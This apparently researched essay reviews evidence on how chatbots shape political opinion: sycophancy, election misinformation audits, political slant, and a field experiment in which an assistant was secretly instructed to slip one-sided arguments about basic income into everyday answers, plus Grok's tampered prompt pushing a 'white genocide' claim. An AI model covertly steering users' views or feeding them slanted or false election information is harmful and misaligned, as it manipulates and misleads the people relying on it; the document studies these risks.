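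The results come mostly from choices about money and probability, such as how to split a small sum. Participants had no public position to defend on these questions, unlike a lifelong supporter of gun control discussing that issue. This may be why Conlon and Schwardmann found convergence while Hewitt and colleagues found none between Democrats and Republicans. Sycophancy is also a less obvious explanation for the DeliberationBench result, because a chatbot can be measurably sycophantic and still bring people closer together.

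Walter's control group provides another small piece of evidence. Six minutes with a chatbot that tried to validate people's views on Ukraine did not widen the gap between liberals and conservatives.

Whether companies will make their chatbots more flattering depends partly on what users want. Rathje and colleagues found that people prefer agreement to challenge. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both findings could be true if users like some validation but dislike too much of it. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

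People can also get one-sided answers by asking one-sided questions. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao found that people who looked for information on contested topics with an AI search tool made more biased queries than people who used an ordinary search engine. The bias was worse when the AI shared their opinion. Someone who asks why rent control fails may get an accurate answer that never mentions the tenants it has helped, while someone who asks how it protects tenants may get an equally accurate one that never mentions its failures. The two may then be further apart than before. Conlon and Schwardmann's standardised tasks leave less room for this because everyone starts with the same description of the problem.

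### The argument that AI moderates opinion

Several writers argue that chatbots will reverse some of the division they blame on social media. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews distinguishes technologies that make people's views of reality diverge, such as the printing press and social media, from those that make them converge, such as network television. A social media feed shows each user different material, chosen to hold their attention, whereas a language model gives most people who ask the same question roughly the same answer. Companies also train their models on much the same text.

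Matthews's main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. After an immigration officer shot a woman in her car in Minneapolis, users of X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok answered that she had not, which annoyed many conservatives. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini give similar answers.

The philosopher Dan Williams, quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), makes the related argument that social media shifts power from experts to the public, while language models are "a technocratising force" that shifts influence back. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds a commercial reason. AI companies' most important customers are businesses such as law firms and banks, which need accurate answers, and ordinary users benefit from models built to that standard.

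The best-known attempt to test the idea is *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, by the Financial Times journalist Burn-Murdoch. He used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and social beliefs to examine how popular chatbots shape political conversations. The responses came from the Cooperative Election Study, a US survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Burn-Murdoch concluded that every chatbot he tested nudges people away from the most extreme positions.

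This is evidence about the direction in which chatbots push people. Kotran describes the exercise as a simulation, and it does not show how far real people would move (the *a* in the formula). UnHerd (2026) published a sharper criticism, calling the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science.

Experiments with real people support part of the argument. In DeliberationBench, six models from different companies, including Grok, moved opinions in much the same way, and the changes resembled those of people who had spent hours with balanced briefings and experts. This fits the idea that chatbots pull people towards a shared and fairly well-informed position. But the parties did not move closer together, so there is better evidence that chatbots spread expert opinion than that they reduce polarisation. A ten-minute conversation may move people too little to visibly narrow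 the gap on issues that already divide the parties.

Matthews regards sycophancy as the main reason to doubt his theory, because a sycophantic chatbot answers each user differently. He suspects that the worst cases, in which an AI supports a user's delusions, involve a minority of users with very long conversation histories. Experiments with short, single conversations can't test this. An assistant that remembers a user's politics for years might drift further towards that user's views than any chatbot researchers have tested.

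Convergence would not always be welcome either. In the mid-1960s, about 90% of the American televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three network news programmes. This gave the country a shared picture of events, but Matthews points out that it was also a narrow one. In 1961, CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses.

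The argument also depends on people using chatbots instead of social media. Kotran cites Pew Research Center surveys in which a quarter of US adults used a chatbot daily and 42% used one to look for information. Those figures don't show whether people spend less time on social media as a result. Someone could check a claim with a chatbot for two minutes and still spend an hour on a partisan feed.

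People may also start choosing chatbots by political leaning, as many already choose news channels. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reports that in Burn-Murdoch's analysis, Grok nudged people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. If each camp in the opening example used a chatbot that leaned mildly its way, one at 40 and the other at 60, the gap between the camps would still fall from 40 to 38. If companies then tuned the chatbots to please those audiences, moving them to 20 and 80, the gap would grow to 42.

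## What do ordinary chatbots tell people about politics?

Ordinary chatbots can influence political opinion only if people ask them about politics or something with a political side. Most conversations have no political side, but the share that do rises sharply around an election.

### How often people ask

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only 0.51% were about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%. That is 25 conversations at most, so the figure is very rough.

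Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The share about elections or voting was roughly ten times that of the earlier week. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures.

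These percentages depend heavily on what counts as political. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a newsletter analysis of data Anthropic released for April and May 2026, put politics at about 0.5% of US conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. The analysis used a narrower category, "politics and public record", which probably explains most of the gap from the 5.75% figure. Nearly half of these conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

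Even 0.5% of chatbot conversations can be a large number. If 50 million people each have ten conversations a week with a chatbot, and 0.5% of those are about elections, that makes 2.5 million conversations a week. If 0.01% are requests for voting advice, that makes another 50,000. According to Free Systems, Facebook's executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw, but this did little to settle the argument about Facebook's influence.

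The share of conversations about politics is also a poor measure of how many people ask chatbots about it. A voter who has 200 conversations in the months before an election and asks about the ballot in one of them has consulted a chatbot about voting, even though only 0.5% of their conversations were about it.

Survey estimates of how many people use AI for election information vary with the question asked. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites one survey in which 8% of US adults had done so and another in which 40% had. In Britain, the UK AI Security Institute found that about one in eight voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 general election. Many more people see AI-written summaries at the top of search results without choosing to use a chatbot. About 65% of Americans say they see these at least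 sometimes.

Use of chatbots for political information could grow quickly. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* points out that 4% of US voters looked for political information online in 1996, and 29% did in 2004.

### Wrong dates and missing candidates

The day before the midterms, NPR, the US public radio network, published *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report on a large test of chatbots' answers to voters' questions. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test. The test covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products on 63 closely fought races, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

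Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the NPR report. In October, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on a third of voting questions, Copilot on a quarter and ChatGPT on a tenth. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

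Anthropic replied that the researchers had run part of the test through its API, a connection meant for software developers, so some of Claude's usual safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers from the API and the website and found them similar.

Other tests have produced much higher error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Overall, 90% of the election answers failed, but some of these had no factual errors, because an answer could also fail for bias or choice of sources.

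Search results contain errors too. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that the first page of search results repeated false claims, or failed to challenge them, more often than chatbots did. The UK AI Security Institute had some people look up political issues with a chatbot and others with a search engine, and both groups learned about the same amount.

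Voters who miss a deadline have no second chance. A chatbot can answer questions about deadlines by directing people to their state's election website, but in a States United Democracy Center study of nearly 1,000 answers, AI products did so less than half the time.

### Asking whom to vote for

NPR also ran its own test, asking five chatbots about New York races while posing as three voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, a conservative opposed to gun regulations, and an independent worried about the cost of living. All five declined to recommend anyone at first. NPR then said that the voter was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates to consider, but none gave one to the independent.

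The Princeton researchers, who put questions to ChatGPT through real users' accounts, got a very different result. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. But NPR pressed the chatbots after they refused, while the Princeton researchers asked each question afresh. Their example request also resembles the one from NPR's independent, since the voter cares most about the cost of living. Both parties promise to lower prices, so that preference hardly points to a candidate, whereas a preference for stricter abortion laws more or less identifies a party.

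This makes the lists less alarming than they sound. Printed voter guides also match stated preferences to candidates' records, and Anthropic defended Claude's lists on those grounds. Such a guide can still steer people if it matches them to the wrong candidates.

In countries with many parties, chatbots' voting advice often favours a few of them. Before the Dutch election of 2025, the national data protection authority gave chatbots the views of voters who matched particular parties. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), one of the same two parties came top in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% with one chatbot. Several parties almost never appeared, even for voters who agreed with them on everything. In a Danish test described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates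 and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some models never put the Conservatives first.

The favoured Danish parties range from the far left to the free-market right, so a left-wing bias can't be the whole explanation. The Copenhagen researchers note that most chatbots are trained mainly on English-language sources, typically American ones. A model with little information about a small party may default to parties it has more information about.

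### Where the answers come from

Chatbots now often search the web before they answer, so their political answers depend partly on what other people have published. In September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit in Politico's magazine. They looked for citations of sites that resemble local newspapers but belong to partisan networks. Two of these sites, The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator, covered the Senate race in Alaska. The Independent belongs to a progressive network, and a Republican-aligned group is behind the Navigator.

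Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 chatbot answers cited at least one partisan news site. The rate ranged from 29% for Grok to 71% for ChatGPT. Only one answer labelled a site as partisan. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, probably because the progressive networks had published much more in that period.

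NewsGuard built its prompts around twelve partisan sites, so the audit shows what can happen when such sites cover a subject, not how often voters see them. The ranking is also unreliable because it is based on only 24 answers from each chatbot. NewsGuard has a financial interest in the problem too, since it sells a browser extension that labels news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Still, the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain why the chatbots almost never gave warnings. Campaigns have noticed that published text turns up in chatbots' answers, and some now write with that in mind.

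### The same question from different people

Most audits test chatbots without giving them any information about the user. But ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations, and months of discussion about union organising or hunting can reveal a good deal about a user's likely politics.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested whether this matters by recruiting 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions through each person's own account from 31 October to 3 November 2026. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, voting advice and local election news. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off.

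Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Neither model was told whether ChatGPT had used its memory.

ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so a difference between one answer with memory and one without could be chance. To account for this, the researchers measured how much two answers without memory differed, then how much more a pair differed when one answer had used memory. The extra difference was 0.12 SD, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. That is equivalent to one answer in ten moving by one point and the rest staying the same.

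With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The evidence that answers move in this direction is weaker than the evidence that memory changes them at all. The researchers found no substantial change in tone or sources, so the slant seems to come from which points an answer emphasises.

Users would find an effect this small very hard to notice. It would also barely change the average answer across the country, because answers shift in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans. But it could give the two groups slightly different pictures of the same race, as sycophancy might. The results are preliminary, and the comparison may understate personalisation because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and rough location even with memory off.

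Fortune (2025) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that collected 16 million answers from AI models about the 2024 election. The models' answers changed, to varying degrees, when the user added a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic".

### Why audits of slant disagree

Audits of political slant often seem to contradict each other. These four all included some version of Claude.

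| Audit | What the chatbot had to do | Who judged | Result for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, June 2026 | Answer policy questions in 30 words | A reporter | 43% of answers gave only a left-leaning position, 57% gave both sides |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Answer questions about the news | Experts | Biased answers leaned left |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Take Anthropic's own test of even-handedness | Not stated | 99% |
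| The Stochastic Parrot, October 2026 | Respond to 36 pairs of mirror-image requests | Two AI models | Even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs |

The results differ partly because the audits tested different model versions. The Post used Claude Opus 4.8, while the two October audits used newer models. The audits also measured different things.

The Washington Post took its questions from academic research and chose subjects on which left and right have recognisable positions, such as campaign finance. It limited answers to 30 words, which leaves room for one argument or two very short ones. OpenAI's model gave only a left-leaning position 80% of the time, and Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions*. With 300 words, a model might well have added the other side's case. The limit may therefore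 show which argument a model gives first, but it exaggerates how one-sided the model's ordinary answers are.

Political quizzes put even more pressure on a chatbot to choose a side. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with quizzes designed to place people on a partisan scale. These quizzes ask whether the respondent agrees with a statement, a question that a chatbot in ordinary use might decline to answer. Whoever scores the quiz then has to decide how to treat refusals. If a model refuses the questions on which it would have looked most balanced, leaving them out makes it look more partisan than it is.

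Mirror-image requests avoid some of these problems. A tester might ask for an email urging a neighbour to vote Republican, then for the same email on behalf of the Democrats, and compare the two. In The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused to write the Republican email in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic one in 1 of 10. The result deserves caution because it comes from a largely automated website, but it shows the kind of difference that a test asking only for opinions would miss. Mirrored requests can also miss bias, since a model can write equally good speeches for both parties and still lean one way when asked a direct question.

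Results also depend on who judges the answers. In the Parrot's test, one AI judge passed Claude Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 pairs and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 34, while the other passed each of them on 35. The judges agreed closely, but they may share a bias because they learned from much the same text. Human judges have their own political views. The Princeton researchers used judges from rival companies, which protects against a model favouring its maker's products but not against a bias common to all the judges.

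The hardest disagreement is about what counts as neutral. A chatbot asked "How have the tariffs affected the country?", one of the Princeton questions, could give equal space to supporters and critics, aim for the position of the average voter, or report what most economists have found, which might suit one party better. An auditor who expects any one of these will find the other two biased. The choice of sources raises the same difficulty. If ratings class most mainstream US newspapers as left-leaning, a chatbot that cites them may be reflecting the available reporting or favouring the left, and counting citations cannot show which.

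Grok's results show how much these choices matter. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok's biased answers in the Forum AI study mostly tilted right. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that in the Post's test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but gave exclusively left-leaning answers even more often. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one.

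Together, the audits support the view that most chatbots lean somewhat left on US policy questions when they have to be brief, but they don't support any single figure for how far they lean.

### Does a slant change what users think?

Experiments suggest that slanted chatbot answers can influence people even when nobody has told the model to persuade. But a slanted answer does not necessarily change anyone's mind. Badouard (2026) notes in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* that media sociologists since the 1950s have mostly found that the press and broadcasters have limited, indirect effects, because people take their cues from friends and family.

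*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment, in which 1,506 people were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The assistant was set to favour one side, so a person who typed "Social media is" might see a suggestion about keeping in touch with family or about harm to teenagers, depending on the side. People with the assistant tended to argue for the side it favoured, and in a survey afterwards, their own opinions had also shifted that way.

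Writing something down may itself change what a person believes, much as participants in the GPT-4 debates tended to move towards the side they had to defend. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) repeated the finding with 2,582 people in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, using subjects such as the death penalty. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect on their attitudes. The information in the suggestions did not fully explain the effect, so this kind of influence differs from open persuasion, where fact-heavy arguments work best.

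In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) had about 300 Democrats and Republicans talk freely with a chatbot while doing two tasks. In one, they formed opinions on little-known political topics. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money between services such as education and public safety. The researchers gave some chatbots a liberal slant and others a conservative one. Participants moved towards the chatbot's side in both tasks, even when it was the opposite of their own. Those who knew more about AI seemed to move slightly less.

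In all three studies, the researchers deliberately biased the model, probably making it more biased than an ordinary assistant. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) came closer to everyday conditions. In that study, 935 registered US voters discussed the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, and the researchers didn't ask the models to favour either candidate. The Democratic nominee's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the voters had agreed to a political conversation that many would never start.

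Accurate information from a chatbot can change someone's vote, so a change of mind after talking to one doesn't prove that the chatbot is slanted. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. Those who used an AI voter guide based on nonpartisan data chose candidates closer to their own policy views than people who used whatever source they preferred. They also reported less hostility towards the other party. To distinguish this influence from bias, researchers need to know which way people moved and whether the facts justified it.

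Slant probably matters most in contests where voters know least. Fisher and colleagues found some of their effects on obscure topics, and Claude's users most often want help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a California Democrat who turned to Claude because he felt overwhelmed at having to research 61 candidates for governor. According to the newspaper, current chatbots probably favour candidates who speak up more in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. In such a race, this may be a bigger bias than any lean to the left or right.

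## Does AI persuasion work in everyday chatbot use?

On 14 May 2025, an X user asked Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered, then added a paragraph about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that Grok did much the same when asked to explain a message from the Pope in terms of the video game Fortnite. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (404 Media, 2025) describes a similar reply to a question about a baseball player's statistics. The genocide claim is unfounded. South African police data suggest that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that theft is the usual motive.

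Grok's developer, xAI, said an employee had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, California time, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". When Fortune asked, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim as real. But chatbots can be wrong about their own instructions, and some of Grok's replies presented the claim as disputed. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees changing them without review. Three months earlier, xAI had blamed an employee for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

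The episode showed that whoever controls a chatbot's instructions can push a political claim into conversations about almost anything. But this attempt was too clumsy to stay hidden. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show and got the same material back (Newsday, 2025). She concluded that someone had written the response into the system and mistakenly made it come up far more often than intended. A more careful instruction might have escaped attention for months. Velez and colleagues ran a field experiment in 2026 to find out how far such an instruction could move opinion.

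### An assistant with a hidden aim

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and image features like those of commercial chatbots. They emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. They asked people who already used another chatbot to bring a document describing their preferences, so that the new one would have some information about them from the start. They paid participants to use the service for about four weeks, for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims.

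This preparation matters because ordinary survey experiments could understate the influence of a real assistant. People in those experiments talk once to an unfamiliar chatbot, while a company's assistant has information about its users and can return to a subject week after week. Over the four weeks, participants' average trust in the new assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks. One group of 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. Another 632 also kept it, but were due to have a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. For the remaining 1,422, the researchers gave the assistant a confidential instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income.

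Under the instruction, the assistant was to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, then add "one or two sentences" of argument "as a natural continuation, not a lecture", at most once per conversation. If no such subject came up, it was to leave the argument out. For example, someone who asked how robots might affect warehouse work could get an ordinary answer that ended by presenting a basic income as a way to cushion job losses. A second AI model checked these additions and removed closing paragraphs in which the argument seemed forced.

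Velez and colleagues chose a basic income because they expected people's views on it to be easy to change. Politicians rarely discuss it, so few Americans have firm views, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible reason to promote it. OpenResearch, a nonprofit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied such payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

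At the end of September, 2,566 participants answered three questions about a basic income. Those assigned to the overt conversation then had it, while the rest chatted about autumn. Everyone then answered the questions again.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude shift (95% interval) | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
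| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month (95% interval) | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical length of the sentences naming a basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words per conversation |

The stealth effect on attitudes is only just distinguishable from zero, and the effect on the hypothetical vote cannot be distinguished from zero. The shift in attitudes was 0.05 points on a five-point scale, about the same as the effect of a single television advert in the 2016 experiments. Participants answered one of the three questions every week, and the stealth group did not differ detectably from the others in any of those surveys, nor was there a clear sign that an effect built up over time.

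### Why so little of the argument got through

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economic news story and a list of suggested questions about the economy, to create more chances for the subject to come up. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

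Even with this help, the assistant mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. It would have had fewer chances to bring up most other political subjects. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the service, and economic problems made up 1.8%, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

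Some mentions also barely argued for anything. When the assistant was supposed to oppose a basic income, it often described the benefits first and then expressed mild doubts. For their main calculation, the researchers therefore counted only conversations in which it clearly argued its assigned side. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who had at least one of these by 51 percentage points. The average effect on people who got the argument is then:

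effect of assignment ÷ rise in exposure = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The interval for this estimate runs from 0.00 to 0.14. If the vaguer mentions also changed some minds, the effect of the clear arguments must have been a little less than 0.07.

This figure helps to separate the two steps of persuasion, exposure and acceptance. The overt conversation had roughly ten times the effect of the stealth instruction. Only about half the group got the argument, which accounts for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of five comes from the argument's weaker effect on the people who got it. On these numbers, a company that got the argument to every user would still have had only a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation.

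The most obvious reason is that people saw so little of the argument. Those who received it did so in fewer than three conversations on average over the eight weeks, usually in a couple of sentences at the end of an answer about something else. People were unlikely to object to a passing remark, so the assistant rarely had an objection to answer. If chatbots persuade largely through the number of claims they make, as Hackenburg and colleagues suspect, two sentences leave room for very few.

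Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because participants answered the questions as soon as it ended, whereas someone in the stealth group might have read the argument a month earlier. In the 24 hours before the final survey, about a quarter of respondents had a conversation in which the argument could come up. Among them, the estimated effect on those who got the argument was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. For a one-week window, it was 0.09 SD. These comparisons are less reliable than the main one because people chose when to talk about money or work, but they are consistent with other studies in which effects faded over time.

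The tenfold gap would therefore probably have narrowed with time. If the overt conversation kept about 40% of its effect after a month, as the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied in Britain did, about 0.14 SD would remain, which is four times the stealth effect. Velez and colleagues had planned to survey everyone again after four weeks, but cancelled because the stealth effect was so small.

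To test whether more exposure changed opinions more, the researchers replayed each participant's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to follow the instruction. People in the top third of these predictions went on to have an average of 1.87 conversations containing the argument, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. This is limited evidence against a benefit from repetition, because the whole effect was so small that the test could easily have missed one, and even the top third averaged fewer than two of these conversations in eight weeks.

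### Hidden arguments on an assigned subject

Secrecy probably did not make the argument weak. In July, before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested hidden instructions on another subject. They had the assistant argue to about half of the participants that social media is good for mental health, and give the rest a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with it. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 SD afterwards and by 0.10 SD three weeks later. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the instructions ended, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero.

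*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* also found that undisclosed arguments changed some opinions on defence spending, a subject the researchers chose. Participants generally trusted the chatbot and often treated it as a neutral aide.

The choice of AI models doesn't explain the small effect either. The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, by default, and participants could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test with 1,000 people, a single conversation shifted attitudes to a basic income by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. The same models were therefore very persuasive when someone gave them a topic and a willing listener.

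### What the provider stood to lose

Even this restrained instruction made some users suspicious. Compared with people who had used the ordinary assistant throughout, the stealth group rated their assistant 0.13 SD higher for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 SD higher for seeming biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it to a friend and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it.

Measured in standard deviations, the instruction therefore reduced users' willingness to keep using the assistant about three times as much as it changed their opinions. These differences were only just statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked. The stealth group still sent about as many messages as everyone else during the study and trusted the assistant just as much. But participants earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten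 conversations, which gave them a reason to keep using it that ordinary users lack.

Open persuasion would have been much easier to notice. People who had the overt conversation rated their chatbot 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade them than people who had talked about autumn rated theirs. The researchers also took 437 messages that the stealth assistant had answered by mentioning a basic income, and generated the replies that an openly persuasive assistant would have given. A reward model trained to predict what users like scored the stealth reply higher in 67% of all cases, and in 80% of those where the openly persuasive reply also mentioned a basic income.

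Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to find an instruction that makes its chatbot persuasive without users noticing. That seems right when users can easily switch to a rival. The conclusion is less reassuring when people have no good alternative, or when a government has ordered the company to slant its chatbot and would accept the loss of some users.

### What a more determined company could do

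The conclusion is based on one topic, and the researchers expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a major election, where people's views are firmer. A company could instead give its chatbot a general lean to the left or right. The chatbot would then have many more chances to influence users, but an outside auditor could look for the slant in many more answers.

The researchers also paid people to keep talking to the assistant and prompted them to discuss the economy, which probably made persuasion easier than it would normally be. Some features worked in the opposite direction. Participants had agreed to take part in a study in which they might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them warier than ordinary users. They had also used the assistant for only eight weeks, so the study can't show how persuasive an assistant could be after years of use, with a detailed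 memory of its user. People who trusted the assistant more at the start seemed to move further (0.06 SD, compared with 0.02), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also used a written instruction instead of training the model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model made open models about a third more persuasive in overt conversations. The same improvement would raise the stealth effect only from 0.034 to about 0.045 SD. Training a model specifically for stealth might increase the effect further, because the model could learn which openings and brief remarks work best, but nobody knows by how much.

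A greater concern may be an instruction to ignore politics until the user brings it up, then give a full but one-sided answer. The social media instructions worked in roughly this way and had five times the effect of the instruction about a basic income. Users would have less reason to be suspicious because they had asked about the subject themselves.

The weakness of this approach is that people rarely ask political questions. Only 0.7% of conversations on the researchers' service were about the 2026 midterm elections. But the experiment ended a month before the vote, so it did not test this kind of slant when it would probably matter most. Election questions are far more common on Election Day, and the effect of an answer given just before the vote would have little time to fade.

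It also did not test biased sources, which Velez and colleagues think could have larger effects than their instruction. Outsiders can try to bias a chatbot's sources without the company's help. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes tests by The Washington Post of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election website controlled by one man. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Those figures do not show whether any voter changed their mind.

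### Getting people's attention

The Oxford researcher Felix Simon made the general argument before the experiment's results came out. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteer for long, information-heavy conversations and treat the chatbot as a trusted source. Linch also thinks that current AI systems out-persuade professionals in the lab but probably not outside it.

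The field experiment supports this view, though its participants did pay attention to the assistant, often several times a week, just not as a source of political argument. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet will read the answer closely but may skip a remark about government payments at the end. The size of a chatbot's audience is therefore a poor guide to how many people its owner could persuade.

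The best reply to Simon is that campaigns can buy attention. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI would cost $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. If that is right, AI lets campaigns do something they can already do, but more cheaply. But the estimate depends on people agreeing to talk, and few voters replied when one campaign tried chatbots by text message in 2026.

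### Small effects and close votes

A small effect could still matter if it reached enough people, and Velez and colleagues say that one of this size could matter in a close election. Suppose that 10 million people are about to vote on a ballot measure, and 3 million of them use the same chatbot. If stealth persuasion moved 1% of those users from no to yes, yes would gain 30,000 votes and no would lose 30,000. The margin would change by 60,000 votes, or 0.6 percentage points, which is enough to reverse a defeat of 50.2% to 49.8%.

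This example favours the persuader. The estimated effect is 1 percentage point, but the true effect could be zero. The estimate also comes from an experiment in which the assistant argued against each person's existing view, whereas a company promoting one side would spend much of its effort on users who already agreed. However, the experiment was too small to rule out an effect two or three times the estimate.

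Votes for well-known candidates would be harder to move. In the 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, one overt conversation raised the share choosing Kamala Harris by about 2 percentage points. If stealth persuasion again had a tenth of the effect, it would move 0.2% of users, or 6,000 people in the same electorate, and change the margin by about 0.1 points. A company could not know in advance which contest would be that close, so it would have to slant its answers to users everywhere to have a chance of deciding it, and risk someone noticing.

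## Have campaigns and covert operations moved opinion with AI?

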